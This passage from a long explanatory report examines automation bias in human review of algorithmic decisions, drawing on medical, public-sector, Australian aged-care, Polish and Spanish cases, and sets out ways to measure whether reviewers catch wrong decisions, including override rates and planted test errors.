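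A 2026 preprint, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, reports a trial with a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. All 72 AI-trained physicians received six cases with the model's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a traffic light and accuracy rating for each recommendation. The researchers averaged these ratings from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

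This suggests that at least part of the bias comes from not knowing which outputs to doubt, since a general warning was unlikely to help the Pakistani physicians with a particular case. But the experiment favoured the traffic light, because the researchers had written the errors into one set of recommendations and there was no particular reason to expect the three rating models to repeat them. When language models make errors on their own, several may well make the same one, and a green light would then make the physician more confident in it. The wide interval also means that the real benefit could be quite small.

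### Public officials and stereotypes

Unlike radiologists and physicians, who diagnose patients, public officials often have to judge a person, and the advice they receive may fit a prejudice they already hold. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023), reports three experiments in the Netherlands that tested this. Participants made a decision about school teachers with the help of a prediction. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert.

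The first experiment, with 605 people, found no sign that participants followed the algorithm more than the expert. A second, with 904, confirmed this but also found what Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence. Participants were more likely to follow negative advice about a teacher when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group. Whether the advice came from a machine or a person made no significant difference.

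The result is weaker evidence against automation bias than it may seem, because Alon-Barkat and Busuioc measured whether people defer to a machine *more than to a human adviser*. Someone who approves every recommendation, whether from an expert or an algorithm, would show no automation bias on this measure. Uncritical review is still a problem for a claimant refused by software, even if the official would have been equally uncritical of a colleague.

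Selective adherence also produces a type of error that overall rates don't show. Suppose the invented agency's reviewers catch 30% of wrongful refusals, and that these refusals are split equally between two groups of claimants. The reviewers might catch 40% in a group they find sympathetic and 20% in a group they associate with fraud. The combined process would then discriminate even if the software treated both groups identically.

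The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants. Like the participants in the earlier experiments, they didn't favour the algorithm, but this time Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no selective adherence either. They suggest this was because civil servants had recently heard a great deal about discrimination by algorithm. Shortly before the experiment, a scandal had broken over the Dutch tax authority's false accusations of fraud against thousands of parents who received childcare benefits, many of them from migrant backgrounds. The explanation is plausible but untested. If it is right, the improvement could fade as people forget the scandal. But civil servants may simply differ from the members of the public in the earlier experiments.

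*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, examined how professionals oversee a discriminatory AI system. About 1,400 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. Some received recommendations from a system that discriminated, and others from one programmed to be fair. Participants were equally likely to follow either system. Their oversight did not prevent the first system's discrimination, and their own biases still affected decisions made with the fair system.

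It would have been hard for the participants to do otherwise, because discrimination is often invisible in a single case. A lender can reject a woman for a reason that looks sound, and only a comparison with similar men would show that something is wrong. Reviewers who see files one at a time never make that comparison. In follow-up interviews, participants also said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, so some might not have intervened even if they had noticed the discrimination.

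### When reviewers resist a bad score

Child welfare screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did considerably better. They take calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which ones the county should investigate, and since 2016 a computer tool has shown them a risk score. Because of a technical fault, the tool showed wrong scores for some families. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared how screeners responded to correct and incorrect scores. The screeners changed their behaviour after the tool arrived, so they weren't ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

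This evidence is valuable because it comes from officials making real decisions, where an override takes effort and carries risk. A summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* helps explain their success. The tool had miscalculated information about families' previous contact with child welfare services, but screeners could still see the correct records in the county's data systems. They also used their experience and outside information to send some low-scoring cases for investigation. A screener who had just heard a caller describe an injured child, for example, had good reason to doubt a low score.

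Few benefit reviewers have this much information. Someone who sees only a score and the data behind it can't easily tell when the data is wrong. The fault also affected the inputs, which a screener could compare with a record. If the model had instead given too much weight to a correct fact, such as a parent's old benefit claim, checking the records would not have revealed the error.

The finding that screeners were less likely to follow faulty scores than sound ones doesn't mean that they corrected most of the faulty ones. If they had followed 80% of sound scores and 65% of faulty ones, for instance, they would still have accepted most of the faulty scores. The fault was also accidental, so the researchers couldn't assign wrong scores to cases at random, as they would in an experiment. The result shows that officials don't always defer to a machine, but it doesn't establish how much protection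 their judgement gives.

### When people ignore good advice

Scepticism can also make decisions worse. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey examined why people reject statistical forecasts that are better than their own. In several experiments, participants could earn money for accurate predictions, such as how well business students would do on their course, and had to choose between their own forecasts and a statistical model's. People who had seen the model make forecasts, including mistaken ones, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform a human.

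The same person can show both automation bias and algorithm aversion, although they look like opposites. Participants in the aversion experiments saw the correct answers, so they could tell when the model had failed, whereas Skitka's students had to notice each failure themselves while doing something else. A benefits reviewer is usually closer to the students' position, because an agency rarely tells her which of the refusals she signed were wrong. If it tells her about one glaring error, she may start to overrule the software even when it is right.

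Physicians also gained little from good advice in an earlier trial of language models. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians an hour to solve up to six cases. Half the physicians could use a model as well as the usual reference sources. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it. These figures appear in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*.

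Some of the assisted physicians presumably distrusted the model, while others may not have known what to ask it. Either way, they gained little from a model that outperformed them. The trial tested older models and doctors who had less practice with them, so its exact figures are mainly of historical interest. Participants in the 2025 trial had a different problem. Researchers had trained them to use a model, and most of them consulted it, but flawed advice lowered their scores. Physicians need to follow the advice more when it is right and less when it is wrong, and a course that only raises or lowers their general level of trust can't achieve both.

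### When a person and a machine do better together

Agencies often justify human review by saying that people and software have different strengths. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested this claim against over 300 results from more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI performed worse than the better of the two would have done alone. The loss of 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) is fairly small, but many people would have expected a gain.

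The average combines two different results. People and AI together tended to outperform either alone when the people were better at the task, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better. This is probably because people who understand a task better than the machine can tell which outputs to reject, while those who understand it less well have to guess and will reject some good outputs along with the bad.

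The invented agency shows how easily this can happen. Of its 20,000 refusals, 2,000 are wrong and 18,000 are right. If *d* is the reviewers' detection rate and *f* is their false-override rate, review removes 2,000*d* errors and adds 18,000*f* new ones. It reduces the total number of errors only if

2,000*d* > 18,000*f*, or *d* > 9*f*

If 2,000 of an agency's 20,000 automated refusals are wrong, reviewers who reverse 30% of the wrongful refusals and 4% of the correct ones will fix 600 mistakes and make 720. The agency would make fewer mistakes without them. If the software improved until only 2% of its refusals were wrong, reviewers would have to be 49 times as likely to reverse a wrongful refusal as a correct one to fix as many mistakes as they made.

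The agency may still be right to keep its reviewers. Counting errors treats wrongful grants and wrongful refusals as equally bad, but wrongly denying someone the money she needs for rent is usually worse than paying someone who wasn't quite eligible. An agency that gave wrongful refusals twice the weight would count 1,200 against 720 and keep its reviewers. Vaccaro and colleagues also used a demanding standard. An official using the software can do worse than the software alone and still do much better than an official without it, which is the comparison that matters if the law requires an official anyway.

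Most of the experiments in the analysis also predate current language models, which are much better at many tasks than earlier systems. Based on the analysis's findings, a person and a machine together should now be less likely to beat the machine alone on tasks where it has overtaken people. But a reviewer who can phone the claimant can get information that even a better model would lack. An agency that wants its reviewers to improve decisions should send them the cases where this information could change the result.

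### What raises or lowers the bias

Across these experiments, people monitor a machine less closely when they have competing tasks. Inexperienced people follow more wrong advice than experts, but experts are far from immune. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more as outputs become harder to verify. A reviewer can compare £3,000 of earnings with a payslip in seconds, but checking a one-page summary of a 50-page interview means reading the interview. A proper check could easily take up the time the summary saved.

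The same article finds that visual or written explanations of an output don't consistently reduce automation bias and occasionally make people trust a wrong recommendation more. This isn't surprising if the explanation comes from the system that made the mistake. For example, "Another adult lives with the claimant" sounds like a good reason to cut her home care, but it doesn't tell the reviewer that he moved out in October. The case of the child welfare screeners, who had access to correct records, suggests that independent evidence is more useful.

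The experiments are much better evidence of the direction of automation bias's effects than of their size. Researchers don't yet have an agreed way to measure how complex a checking task is, so it is difficult to apply a number from one field to another. The 41% figure from the flight simulator doesn't predict how many errors a benefits reviewer will miss, and the 20% of wrongly labelled mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly isn't a general detection rate for junior staff.

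The experiments' artificial conditions could exaggerate the bias or hide some of it. Participants have less reason to be careful when no patient will die and no claimant will lose her home, and physicians in a trial can't examine an invented patient or ask her another question. But people who know that researchers are watching may check more than usual. Researchers also make errors common so that they have enough to measure. The advice was wrong on 12% of events in the simulator, 30% of the later mammograms and half of the cases in the physicians' trial. Real software may be wrong much less often, which would give its users less reason to stay alert.

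We also learn little about habit from short experiments. Skitka's students dealt with 100 events in total, far fewer than an official who approves 300 refusals a day. She may become quicker at spotting a familiar coding error, or she may stop reading the files. Only a test in her own office would show which, and it would have to use cases whose correct answers the agency already knew. Such a test is possible when a formula determines the payment. When an asylum claim depends on whether officials believe the applicant, researchers could leave a fact out of a summary and see who noticed, but they would have no known correct answer for the decision itself.

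## Giving reviewers the power, time and information to disagree

Reviewers often defer to software because of how their employer organises the work, and European regulators have begun to specify better arrangements. The Dutch data protection authority published its final guidance on 23 July 2025, after a consultation in March. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* summarises the authority's requirements for reviewers, their technology, their working process and the organisation's governance. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, sets out a test in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* that covers reviewers' authority, training, independence and resources. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) takes four conditions from the researcher Sarah Sterz and her colleagues. Reviewers need a way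 to intervene, the relevant information, real freedom to use their judgement, and intentions that fit the job.

### Authority and information

Human review is useful only if the reviewer can change the outcome. The AEPD gives the example of a prison officer who handles a parole application that includes an algorithm's prediction of reoffending. The officer can't change the prediction or the judge's decision, so his presence is no safeguard. The reviewer must also be able to act in time. If software stops a passenger from boarding a flight, a right to overrule it the next morning is of little use.

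Managers can also take away authority that the rules give reviewers. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could change the category, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or banned this because they feared scrutiny from above.

Reviewers need the whole file as well as the data the software used. An official who sees only the council's record, for example, won't learn that the home-care claimant's son has moved out. The Dutch guidance requires reviewers to consider relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, and the AEPD adds that they should know how the organisation collected those inputs.

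Reviewers can miss the one useful document in a 200-page file, and the EDPS warns against overloading people with information. A sensible screen would show each fact that affected the result next to its source document, with the rest of the file one click away.

### Time and competence

The AEPD describes a reviewer who must check 100 reports of 100 pages each in a day. To finish in eight hours, she would have to read about 21 pages a minute and do nothing else. Cigna, an American health insurer, has been criticised over doctors who reportedly signed refusals within seconds.

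If one official reviews all 20,000 of the invented agency's refusals over 220 eight-hour working days, she has about five minutes for each. If a proper check takes 20 minutes, the agency needs four officials. An agency that bought the software to save staff time will be reluctant to hire that many, so it should time some careful reviews before hiring anyone and use the result to decide how many officials it needs.

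A competent reviewer knows both the subject and the software. The AEPD expects a specialist in the relevant field to check an automated diagnosis, since someone with a general qualification may not know enough to dispute it. The EDPS recommends showing reviewers examples of the system's failures, and cites research in which experiencing failures directly during training reduced automation bias.

Training may reduce some kinds of error more than others. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), a later flight-simulator experiment, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. This makes sense, because someone who has learned to distrust a recommendation still gets no warning when the software overlooks something. Training for benefits officials should therefore include files in which the software missed an exemption,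 as well as files in which it made a bad recommendation.

### Targets and reasons

Output targets can discourage disagreement even if nobody forbids it. Suppose signing a refusal takes six minutes and an override takes 20, because the official has to phone the claimant and write up her reasons. In the extra 14 minutes, she could have signed two more refusals. If her manager counts only completed cases, overriding wrong decisions will make her look slow. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were formally responsible for checking debt notices, but, according to the EDPS, performance targets favoured the number of notices over their accuracy.

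A quota for overrides would be no better. Even if 10% of refusals are wrong, an official told to reverse 10% can meet the target by reversing correct refusals. The Dutch guidance has organisations monitor override rates, which is useful as long as managers respond to an unusual rate by checking the files. The AEPD also warns against limits on how many decisions a reviewer may dispute.

The software may create a similar incentive. One Home Office immigration tool asks officials for reasons only if they disagree with it. Developers can learn from those reasons, but having to give them makes disagreeing slower than agreeing.

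An agency could instead require a short reason whether the official confirms or reverses the decision, including a detail she can't give without looking at the evidence, such as the date of a payslip. Some officials would soon paste in stock phrases, but a false statement about a specific document is much easier to catch than an undeserved tick in a box marked "reviewed". If wrongful refusals do more harm than wrongful grants, the agency might reasonably ask for more justification to confirm a refusal than to reverse one.

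### Techniques that make people check

The most direct remedy for anchoring is to have reviewers decide before they see the output. The assessor who would have given a claimant 42 points on her own must record that figure before the screen shows 35, then explain the gap. The EDPS suggests this for tasks that aren't urgent, but the evidence is mixed. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested it with veterinary radiologists who examined X-rays with AI advice. Those who committed to an answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether its advice was right or wrong, and were no better at telling good advice from bad.

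Having reviewers decide before they see the software's output can also make the software unnecessary. An official who reads a whole asylum interview before opening its summary no longer needs the summary. The technique seems best suited to scores and recommendations on a sample of cases small enough for the agency to do the work twice.

Other designs interrupt the reviewer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, gave 199 people a task about reducing the carbohydrates in meals. Some had to make an initial decision, wait, or click a button before they received the AI's advice. These designs reduced overreliance on the AI compared with showing an explanation alone. But participants gave the most effective designs the worst ratings, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more. An official who sees the same prompt 60 times a day may also learn to click through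 it, and a single-session study can't detect this. That may be less of a risk with the traffic lights that helped physicians in the 2026 trial, because they varied from case to case.

Explanations can help or hinder reviewers. EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants with the help of machine recommendations. When a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation, they chose significantly less accurately. EDPS also cites a 2023 study by Vasconcelos and colleagues suggesting that well-designed explanations can reduce automation bias. The findings may differ because an explanation helps when it makes the output easier to check. An official who reads "Earnings of £3,000, from the payslip of 4 May" can check the payslip, but one who reads "similar to previous high-risk claims" has nothing to look up.

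A second reader can catch what the first one missed, but the effect depends on who prevails when they disagree. Suppose each of the invented agency's reviewers has a detection rate of 30% and a false-override rate of 4%, and that their errors are independent:

| Arrangement | Wrongful refusals corrected (of 2,000) | Correct refusals reversed (of 18,000) |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 600 | 720 |
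| Two reviewers, either can reverse | 1,020 | 1,411 |
| Two reviewers, both must agree to reverse | 180 | 29 |

It is optimistic to assume that two reviewers err independently, because officials who see the same misleading screen will tend to make the same mistake, and the second may relax because the first has already checked. In the 2000 simulator experiment, pairs made automation errors about as often as people working alone. The EDPS distinguishes a second reader who checks the first one's decision from two readers who work without seeing each other's answers. Separate readings reduce anchoring, but they double the cost and don't help if both readers have the same incomplete file.

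Agencies can also send only doubtful cases to people. If the invented agency has enough staff to spend ten minutes on every refusal, it could instead spend 50 minutes on each of the 4,000 that the software rates as least certain. Suppose the extra time doubles the detection rate to 60%. If those 4,000 cases contained half of the 2,000 errors, reviewers would correct 600, the same as before. If they contained only 40%, reviewers would correct 480, and the agency would do better to check every refusal quickly.

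The method therefore depends on how well the software's uncertainty matches its mistakes, and EDPS warns that software often can't detect its own limits. A formula that receives £3,000 instead of £300 will produce a wrong answer without flagging any uncertainty. Conflicts between records are a better trigger for review, such as EDPS's example of an income record that contradicts what the claimant declared. The agency should also review some of the cases that the software marks as certain, or it won't find out which mistakes it is missing. Decisions that no person reviews remain solely automated, so the legal safeguards for such decisions still apply.

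### The moral crumple zone

A reviewer who lacks power can still take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human may take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

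People who oversee automated systems may share the blame when those systems fail. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was watching television on her phone. Uber had relied on her to stay alert even though she rarely needed to intervene. US investigators criticised her distraction, but they also faulted a design that did too little to ensure she was paying attention.

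A welfare official who approves 300 refusals a day risks being blamed for the software's errors. If a refusal leaves a family without rent money, her signature is on it, and her manager can point out that she was free to override the software. Disciplining her would not change her workload, screen or targets. The EDPS recommends investigating these causes, not only why the reviewer didn't stop the error. An official deserves some of the blame if she had the time, file and authority to check the case and didn't, but otherwise the blame belongs mainly to whoever designed the job.

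### Australia's aged care algorithm

Australia has gone further and removed the authority to disagree. Its Support at Home programme subsidises help such as cleaning, meals and gardening for older people who want to stay out of residential care. An assessor interviews the applicant and enters the answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), which draws on 11 clinically validated tests. According to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System*, a rules-based algorithm then sorts applicants into funding levels. A second algorithm sets their priority in the queue.

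Australia's aged care algorithm assigns people to one of eight levels, worth from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. A result one level too low can cost someone between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year. A second person, the assessment delegate, formally makes the decision, but the law requires delegates to follow the method in the aged care rules, so they must approve whatever level the algorithm produces. Families deal with an assessor and receive a delegate's decision, although neither can change the level. Both are therefore likely to become moral crumple zones, meaning people who are blamed for a result they don't control.

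The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed data that Australia's health department had collected from 22,002 assessments in a trial that began in April 2023. Its report appears in the department's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026). Taylor Fry mainly considered whether the data could support a system that ran alongside funding decisions, and did not examine whether the system was good enough to replace a human decision-maker. It thought such a system should run for a period before it determined anyone's funding.

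Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that early guidance promised assessors an override. By the time the programme began on 1 November 2025, the department had restricted the override. The new manual allowed it for short-term and residential care, but not for moving someone from, say, level 3 to level 4. In *Senate Speech*, Scarr (2026) complained that a user guide banned overrides by citing a rule that never mentioned them. That omission may not help assessors, though, because an official who must follow a prescribed method generally needs permission to depart from it.

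The government's main argument is consistency. Two people who give the same answers get the same level, whoever visits them. The department also says the algorithm allocates limited public money for aged care according to clinical need. The consistency argument is serious, given how widely American asylum judges differed in their decisions. Labor senator Anita Green told Parliament that "unfettered discretion" for assessors would risk undermining fairness and slowing access, according to Aged Care Insite's *Aged care wait times fall as human override debate intensifies*. The same article reports that waits for medium-priority applicants fell from eight or nine months to five or six by June 2026. But the government had also released 83,000 extra places, so the shorter waits are little evidence for the algorithm.

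Consistency also doesn't help people whom the algorithm consistently puts on too low a level. Its designers had experts estimate from the assessments how much support people would need. No public study has checked whether those estimates match the services people turn out to need.

Between November 2025 and early June 2026, the department received 989 requests for review, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25 under the old system. It had finalised 606 of them:

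| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision changed | 132 |
| Decision affirmed | 92 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
| Not accounted for in Liao's figures | 65 |

Reviewers affirmed or changed 224 decisions. They changed 59% of these, but only 22% of all finalised requests. As with Idaho's budget reviews, neither figure is an error rate, and some decisions may have changed because the applicant supplied new information. The 215 withdrawals are also hard to interpret, since some people may have accepted the result and others may have been too ill to continue.

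### The override bill and the Ombudsman's report

The government began to make exceptions on 3 June, when it announced a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, after the tool had repeatedly rated their cases as less urgent than they were. It also let delegates return an assessment if they found errors in it. On 2 July the Senate passed a bill to restore human override, with only Labor voting against. That morning the aged care minister, Sam Rae, promised that delegates would be able to refer unusual cases to the head of the department, known as the System Governor (Egan, 2026, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*). Labor, which has a majority in the House of Representatives, later shut down debate on the bill there.

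Commonwealth Ombudsman Iain Anderson published his investigation on 26 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that he found the department had administered the system unreasonably and called the tool a "technological black box". The department had defended the tool by citing its trials and consultations, but Anderson said these involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The department also hadn't followed two recommendations from the Robodebt royal commission about explaining automated decisions and having a body audit them. It had published information on the funding algorithm on 6 October, but Anderson said it wasn't yet clear whether outside experts could use this to reproduce results.

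Orange City Life quotes Anderson as saying that "a reasonable person would, in my view, lack confidence" in the system's fairness and consistency. But EconoTimes notes that he didn't check whether the algorithm had judged people's clinical needs correctly, or work out how many it had misjudged. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* reports that Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, says it has more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes. Those examples are a good reason to test the system, but a set of complaints can't establish how often it is wrong.

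Three proposals would let a person change the result:

| Proposal | Who could change the result | When | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override bill | A qualified assessor | The tool has underestimated someone's needs or priority | Passed by the Senate, stalled in the House |
| Ombudsman's recommendation | The assessment delegate | The result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests | Noted by the department |
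| Government's route | The System Governor, after a referral | Exceptional circumstances | Due in January 2027 |

### A general power or a narrow exception

Suppose the tool assesses 100,000 people and puts 5,000 of them one level too low, so that each loses A$10,000 a year. A narrow route that accepts 500 well-chosen cases restores A$5 million a year. Now suppose assessors have a general power to change results, and they correct 40% of those that are too low but mistakenly raise 2% of the other 95,000. They restore A$20 million a year to 2,000 people, but also give A$19 million a year to 1,900 people whose level was already right. In a programme with a fixed budget, that money would come from people still in the queue.

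The government's concern is therefore reasonable, but its estimate of the cost looks high. Rae put the bill's cost at A$6 billion to A$11 billion, which Egan calls unsubstantiated. Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* says that just over 390,000 people had ongoing packages in June 2026. If A$6 billion is an annual figure, it would pay for an increase of about A$15,000 per person. Spread over four years, it could still move 150,000 people up a level worth an extra A$10,000 a year. The override would cost that much only if assessors disagreed with the algorithm very often, and if they were right to disagree, the algorithm would be a much bigger problem than the override.

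The narrow exception is based on the assumption that the tool works well in ordinary cases and fails only in unusual ones. Nobody has shown this. If the algorithm gives too little weight to dementia, for instance, thousands of people will have the same complaint, so a person with dementia isn't exceptional. The government has already had to create a pathway for one disease after the tool failed people who had it. An independent review of both algorithms is due to report in the first half of 2027, and good results would make a narrow exception much easier to defend.

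Until then, the case for a general power seems stronger. In November 2026 a Senate committee also recommended that the law allow human intervention at the point of assessment. The Ombudsman's version has an advantage over the bill because it gives the power to delegates. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair* reports that he found the department had not checked whether all assessors had the required clinical qualifications. A delegate could require the assessor to identify the evidence for a higher level. The department could also publish override rates for each assessment organisation and have a second delegate reread a sample.

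Barring assessors from openly changing the algorithm's result may also encourage them to change it covertly. They still decide whether to record that someone needs "some" or "a lot of" help with washing, so an assessor who is sure the level is wrong may be tempted to adjust the answers until the algorithm produces the one she wants. The department would then lose the consistency it was trying to protect, and its data would no longer show where the algorithm had failed.

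## Testing whether reviewers catch wrong decisions

An agency can give its reviewers authority, time and the whole file and still not know whether they catch mistakes. The override rate, the share of the software's outputs that reviewers change, is the figure it is most likely to have. A low rate may mean that reviewers defer to the software or that the software is usually right.

### Override rates in Poland and Spain

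Poland's former system for sorting unemployed people put about a third of them into the lowest of its three profiles, which in practice offered very little help. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, early statistics showed that clerks overrode the result in just under one case in 100. Most clerks lacked the time to consider the result in detail, and some feared trouble from supervisors. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, says the rules also made it difficult to change someone's profile.

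Clerks may have changed only 1% of the profiles because the software was usually right. About two-thirds of people went into the middle profile, so a careful clerk might often have agreed with it. But the clerks corrected errors in at most 1% of cases, so they could have caught at least half of the errors only if the software was wrong about no more than 2% of people.

That is hard to believe of this software. In *Are the Algorithms Misleading?*, Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) found that its data on unemployed people was unreliable, and that its designers had misapplied a psychometric model and fitted the formula to their own assumptions instead of to the results. Staff seemed to have a low opinion of it too. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work. The low override rate in Poland therefore looks like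 deference caused more by workload and fear than by trust in the software.

Even so, the clerks may have had more influence than the 1% suggests. They had to choose one of 22 set answers to match each person's account of their main obstacle to work, and AlgorithmWatch says that decisions were sometimes adjusted to suit the unemployed person. A clerk who did this by picking a different answer would be recorded as agreeing with the software.

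The Spanish case is harder to interpret. Since 2007, Spanish police have used a system called VioGén to score the risk that a woman who has reported a violent partner will be attacked again, and the score affects how much protection she gets. Officers can change the score, but they keep it in 95% of cases, according to *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* by Eticas, a group that audits algorithms. Eticas concludes that officers in effect leave the decision to the software.

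Professor López-Ossorio, who defends VioGén, told ABC News that officers who have used the tool a lot tend to trust its results, and that it reduces bias in their own judgements. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* says the system performs reasonably well, but also reports that few officers have training in gender-based violence and that some follow the software blindly.

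The figures on harm don't settle whether reviewers catch wrong scores. *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a New York Times investigation reprinted in The Star, says that about 8% of women scored at negligible risk and 14% of those at low risk reported being harmed again. In a judicial review of 98 killings, 55 of the women had one of those two scores. These outcomes are terrible, but a low score didn't guarantee safety. Without the number of women at each risk level, the number of deaths can't show how well the scores separate women at higher and lower risk. The number of deaths also doesn't show how often an officer had evidence that should have led her to raise the score.

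Later harm is also an awkward measure of the officers' decisions, because raising a score gets the woman more protection. If nobody then attacks her, we can't tell from the record whether the officer saved her life or was too cautious.

According to the auditors' findings in the AI Incident Database, officers raised VioGén's risk level in only 5% of cases, and did so less often when they felt overworked. This is the best evidence of deference, because VioGén doesn't become more accurate when the police are busy, so at least some of the agreement probably came from officers who hadn't looked hard enough. But Eticas warns that its sample wasn't representative. It worked from outside because Spain's interior ministry never took up its offer of a free internal audit. With the full records, the ministry could check fairly easily whether officers raise the risk level less often on busy days.

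### What an override rate leaves out

Three quantities determine how well human review works. Let *e* be the machine's error rate, *d* the reviewers' detection rate and *f* their false-override rate. Reviewers miss a share 1 − *d* of the machine's errors and add new errors by changing a share *f* of its correct outputs. The share of all cases that are still wrong after review is

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

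The override rate combines the same quantities differently:

*ed* + (1 − *e*)*f*

It adds good overrides to bad ones. At the invented agency, 2,000 of the 20,000 refusals are wrong, so *e* is 10%. Suppose that two offices could each review all of them:

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate (*d*) | 30% | 3% |
| False-override rate (*f*) | 2% | 5% |
| Wrongful refusals corrected | 600 | 60 |
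| Sound refusals wrongly reversed | 360 | 900 |
| Total overrides | 960 | 960 |
| Override rate | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Errors left after review | 1,760 | 2,840 |

Office A removes 240 errors overall, while Office B adds 840. A manager who saw only the override rate couldn't tell the two offices apart. With *e* at 10%, an override rate of 4.8% is consistent with any detection rate from zero to 48%. A real agency doesn't know *e* either, so the range is even wider.

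The formula assumes that each case has only two possible results, so changing a wrong one makes it right. This assumption holds for a refusal, but with Poland's three profiles, a clerk could replace one wrong profile with another, and an agency would have to count such cases separately.

The easiest way to tell the two offices apart is to have someone recheck a sample of the overrides. At Office A, 600 of the 960 overrides were right, so a sample of 50 would include about 31 correct ones. At Office B, it would include only about three. The recheck would quickly show that most of Office B's overrides were wrong, but neither office would learn much about the errors its reviewers had missed.

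Rechecking the refusals that reviewers confirmed is a much less efficient way to compare the offices. Reviewers at each office confirm 19,040 refusals, of which 1,400 are wrong at Office A and 1,940 at Office B. A sample of 100 from each office would contain about seven errors at Office A and ten at Office B, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The samples would still be worth taking to estimate how many people are losing money they are owed.

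### Planting known errors

An agency can measure the detection rate directly by putting cases with known errors into the reviewers' ordinary queue. It might take a closed file in which the claimant earned £300, change the figure in the software's record to £3,000 and leave the payslip unchanged. A reviewer who compares the two will find the error. Other planted cases should leave something out, such as an exemption, to test for omission errors.

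The test cases must look like real ones, with the same screens and deadlines, and someone must intercept the outcomes before a letter goes out. The agency should tell staff that it runs such tests, without saying which cases are planted. It should use the findings to improve the process before it considers disciplining anyone, or reviewers will learn to hunt for test cases.

The number of planted errors depends on how precise the estimate has to be. For a 95% confidence interval, the usual approximation is

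*n* = 1.96² × *d*(1 − *d*) / *m*²

where *m* is the margin of error. If the agency expects a detection rate near 30% and wants to know it to within 10 percentage points, it needs

*n* = 3.84 × 0.30 × 0.70 / 0.10² ≈ 81

Eighty-one planted errors is a small number beside 20,000 refusals. Office A's reviewers would catch about 24 of the 81, and Office B's would catch two or three. Halving the margin of error to five percentage points would take about 323 planted errors.

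The calculation treats the 81 results as independent. If one official reviewed half of the cases, or if most of them contain the same typing error, the true uncertainty is larger. The result also describes the office as a whole, not individual officials, because an official who missed three of four planted cases may have been unlucky.

Measuring the false-override rate takes more cases than measuring the detection rate, because it must be measured more precisely. The invented agency has nine times as many sound refusals as wrong ones, so an uncertainty of about one point in the false-override rate amounts to 200 decisions, the same as an uncertainty of 10 points in the detection rate. Estimating a false-override rate of 2% to within one point would take about 750 planted sound refusals. Most agencies would do better to recheck real overrides and count the bad ones.

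The main weakness of planted errors is that people tend to invent errors they already know about. If reviewers catch 70% of planted typing errors but most real errors come from outdated council records, the 70% does not measure how well reviewers catch real errors. The agency should base its planted cases on mistakes found in earlier cases and report the detection rate separately for each type of error.

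### Other ways to test reviewers

To test reviewers, an agency can have a second official decide a random sample of real cases from the full file, without seeing the software's output or the first reviewer's decision, and then compare the results. Because the sample is random, the test doesn't depend on anyone's idea of a typical mistake. It also avoids the delay of having a second reader on every case.

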